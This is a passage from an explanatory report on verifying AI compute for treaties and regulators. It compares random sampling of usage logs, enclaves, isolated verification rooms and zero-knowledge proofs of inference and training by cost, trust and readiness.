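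A small sample can deter cheating even when it would probably miss any one false record. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that a treaty member wants to stay in the treaty and cheat in secret, which means avoiding detection every time. If one record in 100,000 is false, checking 459 randomly drawn records a day has an 81% chance of finding a false one within a year. But Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a hardware fault, so both sides need an agreed procedure for investigating failures.

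### Why a sample doesn't bound the total

A total can be badly wrong even if almost every record is right. Suppose a log has one record for each of 10,000 jobs, and one of those jobs was a secret training run labelled as something small. A random sample of 459 records has less than a 5% chance of including that job's record, however much computing the job used.

The verifier can improve its chances by drawing a random chip and minute, instead of a random job, and asking which job was running on that chip then. If the secret run took up 20% of the site's chip time, at least one of 459 draws would almost certainly land on it. The verifier would still need a way to tell that the run's label was false.

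Writing a record every minute limits how much work one false record can hide, but many false records at a large site could still hide a lot. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6.2 × 10^27 eight-bit operations in a year. If 1% of the records showed no work while the chips ran at full speed, the operator would hide 6.2 × 10^25 operations, about six times the EU's threshold for a single model. To be 99% confident of catching an operator that hid 10^25 operations this way, the verifier would need about 2,900 draws over the year.

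That is still a tiny number, so sampling works well for questions about individual records. It suits signatures in particular, because proving them can take up to a thousand graphics cards if every record carries one. The operator could prove the exact sum over the whole log and let the verifier sample the signatures. This would take little more work than proving the sum alone, and the verifier would know roughly how much computing forged records could hide.

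### Adding up the log in an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change its data. The processor then signs a statement of which program ran and what it returned. The operator could load the day's log into an enclave, which would hash the records, compare the resulting roots with the published ones, add up the work, and sign the answer.

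This takes very little computing because the enclave does the work once instead of proving it. At the speed *NovaFabric* reported, joining the hashes takes about three minutes, so one server could probably process the day's 18 gigabytes in well under an hour. A programmer could also change the rule as easily as in a zkVM.

The verifier has to trust the company that made the processor. Anyone who extracted the processor's signing key could sign any total, and the forged statement would look genuine. This is a serious risk because the operator owns the machine and can take it apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that enclaves on existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even the vendors' own.

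An enclave is more reasonable for a domestic regulator that worries mainly about companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that some versions of these security features are already common, because customers want them for ordinary cybersecurity. A regulator could also ask for an enclave's signature and a zero-knowledge proof together. A forger would then have to defeat both the processor and the proof system, and the enclave would add almost nothing to the cost.

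### An isolated room that both sides can watch

Cankaya's preferred design avoids relying on any one manufacturer. It places at least three small computer clusters inside the operator's data center, cut off from every outside network. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All three receive the same data and run the same program. Their answers leave the room only after a comparison shows they match, and the operator and verifier both see exactly what comes out.

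Cankaya cites a precedent from nuclear arms control called CIVET, a system that analyzes radiation readings from a warhead and tells inspectors only whether the warhead passed. But the AI version would handle model weights and customers' data, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. Cankaya also lists basic unanswered questions, including how to power the room and how to feed in data and instructions securely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order."

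A room that only added up usage logs could be much simpler, with three ordinary computers and a one-bit output, but guarding it would still be expensive. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about nine full-time staff, who would cost $900,000 a year at an assumed $100,000 each. That is nearly as much as the whole budget for proving the log.

| Check | What it shows about the committed log | Yearly cost for the reference site | What the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
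|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | few records are false, if the verifier can recognize false ones | negligible | its own random draws | ready |
| Enclave | the exact total | one server, plus staff and audits | the processor's maker | on sale, but doubtful against states |
| Isolated room | the exact total | about $900,000 for guards, plus equipment | its own computer and the guards | a design |
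| Proof of the whole log | the exact total | about $940,000, mostly staff and audits | the proof software | the parts exist, but nobody has published a full-scale test |

The room is more attractive if the parties also need it for other work, such as rerunning sampled AI jobs to check that they match the operator's labels. Adding up the log on the same machines would then cost almost nothing extra. If the verifier wants only a total, a proof is probably the better choice, since it costs about as much and needs no guards or foreign hardware inside the data center.

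### FlashProve and proofs of inference

None of these methods shows what the chips were computing, except where someone reruns a job. Proofs of the computation can do this. Xia and colleagues divide them into three classes:

- Proofs of inference show that a particular model produced a particular output.
- Proofs of training show that the developer carried out each update to a model correctly.
- Audit proofs show some property of a training run or its result, such as how well the finished model does on inputs that an auditor chose.

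An audit proof of that kind can take the same amount of work no matter how long training lasted, but it doesn't show how much compute the developer used.

Proofs of inference have advanced the most. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype. The provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights. It can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given reply. The proofs rely on hash functions, so they should resist quantum computers.

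Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these results for one H100 and 24 processor cores:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes |
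| Prove replies | about 110 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | about 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Check one proof on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only proof for Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the prover works only on the parameters that each token uses and handles requests in batches after the model has replied. Because the reply is already known, the prover can process all its tokens together instead of one at a time. With one request per batch, the speed drops to about 17 tokens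 a second.

Proving every reply is still impractical for a large service. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating the replies, so an operator that served customers with 1,000 chips would need another 72,000 to 94,000 to prove all their work. FlashProve is practical for a sample, though. Proving 459 requests of 1,024 tokens takes 71 minutes on one H100, and the proofs would total 8.6 gigabytes. Extra threads hardly speed up a single check, so the verifier could check one proof per thread. With 24 threads, it would finish all of them in about seven minutes if the checks didn't slow one another down.

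Cankaya calculated what such samples could establish with zkLLM, a 2024 prover that needed 803 GPU-seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 provers could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. One H100 running FlashProve now makes about 9,300 proofs a day, nearly as many as those 100 provers, on a much larger model but with requests half as long. If all of those passed, the upper bound would be about 0.032%.

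FlashProve's most obvious limit is that it accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, while an AI agent working on a long task can use far more. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress." Its researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. They also haven't formally checked the prover. A faulty prover couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights.

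Anthropic suggests regulators could use such proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference instead of training new models. A secret training run produces no customer requests to sample, so the verifier would also need compute accounting to check that the declared replies explain all the work the chips did. Cankaya proposes a version of this, and a proof over usage logs could supply the total.

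### Sampling the steps of a training run

Proofs of training are much harder to make. A long training run has perhaps 100,000 steps, each with a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that computes how to change the weights, and an update. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that researchers considered proofs of large-scale neural network training impractical until very recently. It also describes earlier systems that proved only randomly chosen parts of a run.

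In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to use sampling on the largest models. It works as follows:

- Before training, the developer commits to the data, the initial weights and a description of the model. It then proves one full step on data that the auditor picks.
- During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results, and devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines.
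- The auditor picks a step at random. The developer reruns it on GPUs and passes the results to a zkVM, which checks them against the hashes.
- The zkVM doesn't redo the step. For most of the large matrix products, it recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10^20.

Proving one full training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead propose proving ten full steps and doing about 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000 in total.

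Training would also slow by an estimated 2% to 10%, mostly because the GPUs would have to repeat calculations exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Forcing a fixed order caused a measured slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%, but that test used a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. For a $100 million run, the estimated slowdown would cost $2 million to $10 million, compared with less than $1 million a year for proving the usage log of an entire site.

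The design can check a compute threshold with far fewer samples. If a developer secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would use data outside the commitment, so seven random checks would have a 99% chance of catching it. Extra steps would show up in the count of messages between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000, not including the cost of slower training. Sampling works here because the developer can't hide a large amount of training in a few steps, whereas it could hide a large job in one record.

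These checks don't rely on the chips' own counters, which is an advantage over a usage log. However, they cover only the run that the developer declares, whereas a log proof over an agreed list of chips covers everything those chips recorded, including work that nobody declared as training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept will take about 36 months, until about mid-2029. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model using the same floating-point arithmetic as the GPUs, which nobody has yet done. They want to see this done for a model with at least a million parameters, and say failure would force them to redesign the protocol.

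The first version also leaves out much of how companies now build their best models. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, or models like Maverick that use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Which verdicts apply to usage logs

People who study AI treaties have mostly called zero-knowledge proofs unready, but they were judging proofs about AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that, as of early 2025, such proofs had enormous overhead and didn't hide a model's architecture. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the report put the overhead for training at about 500,000 times. The report also says that counting chip-hours needs no significant research.

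Neither objection applies to a log proof. Adding up a log doesn't involve a model, so there is no architecture to reveal. The computation is also much smaller. More than 99% of the proving work in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design checks multiplications and additions inside the model. They allow 7,500 equations for each SHA-256 compression, so hashing a day of the reference log would take 5.4 × 10^12 equations, about a fifth of what they allow for one full training step. At the proving speed they assume, about 63 GPUs could keep up with the log, and newer provers need far fewer.

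For checking that individual AI workloads ran as declared, Cankaya makes isolated rooms plan A and zero-knowledge proofs plan B, which would replace the rooms "if and when they mature." Cankaya thinks the proofs could already be useful with sampling. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from a workshop on AI verification, describes real-time proofs of inference for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

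| Source | Proofs it judges | Verdict | Does it apply to a log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | AI workloads, especially training | too much overhead in early 2025 | no |
| *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* | training of large models | considered impractical until recently | no |
| Cankaya | sampled AI workloads | a fallback until they mature | the ranking doesn't, but the concern about maturity does |
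| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | sampled training steps | possible, with a proof of concept in about 36 months | the timetable doesn't, because a log needs no proof of training |
| *AViD Workshop 2026* | real-time inference | increasingly plausible | no |

Some of the doubts also apply to proofs over logs. A log prover could use RISC Zero, the zkVM that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose as their reference, and a flaw in it would affect both kinds of proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also predicts that operators could get around monitoring on or beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Such evasion would make a log unreliable before anyone proved anything about it.

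Cankaya's more basic objection is that a total can't show whether a company ran only approved models or used them for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model. This is a strong argument against relying on log proofs for a treaty that restricts which models are run or what they are used for, but it is much weaker when the rule limits a site's total computing.
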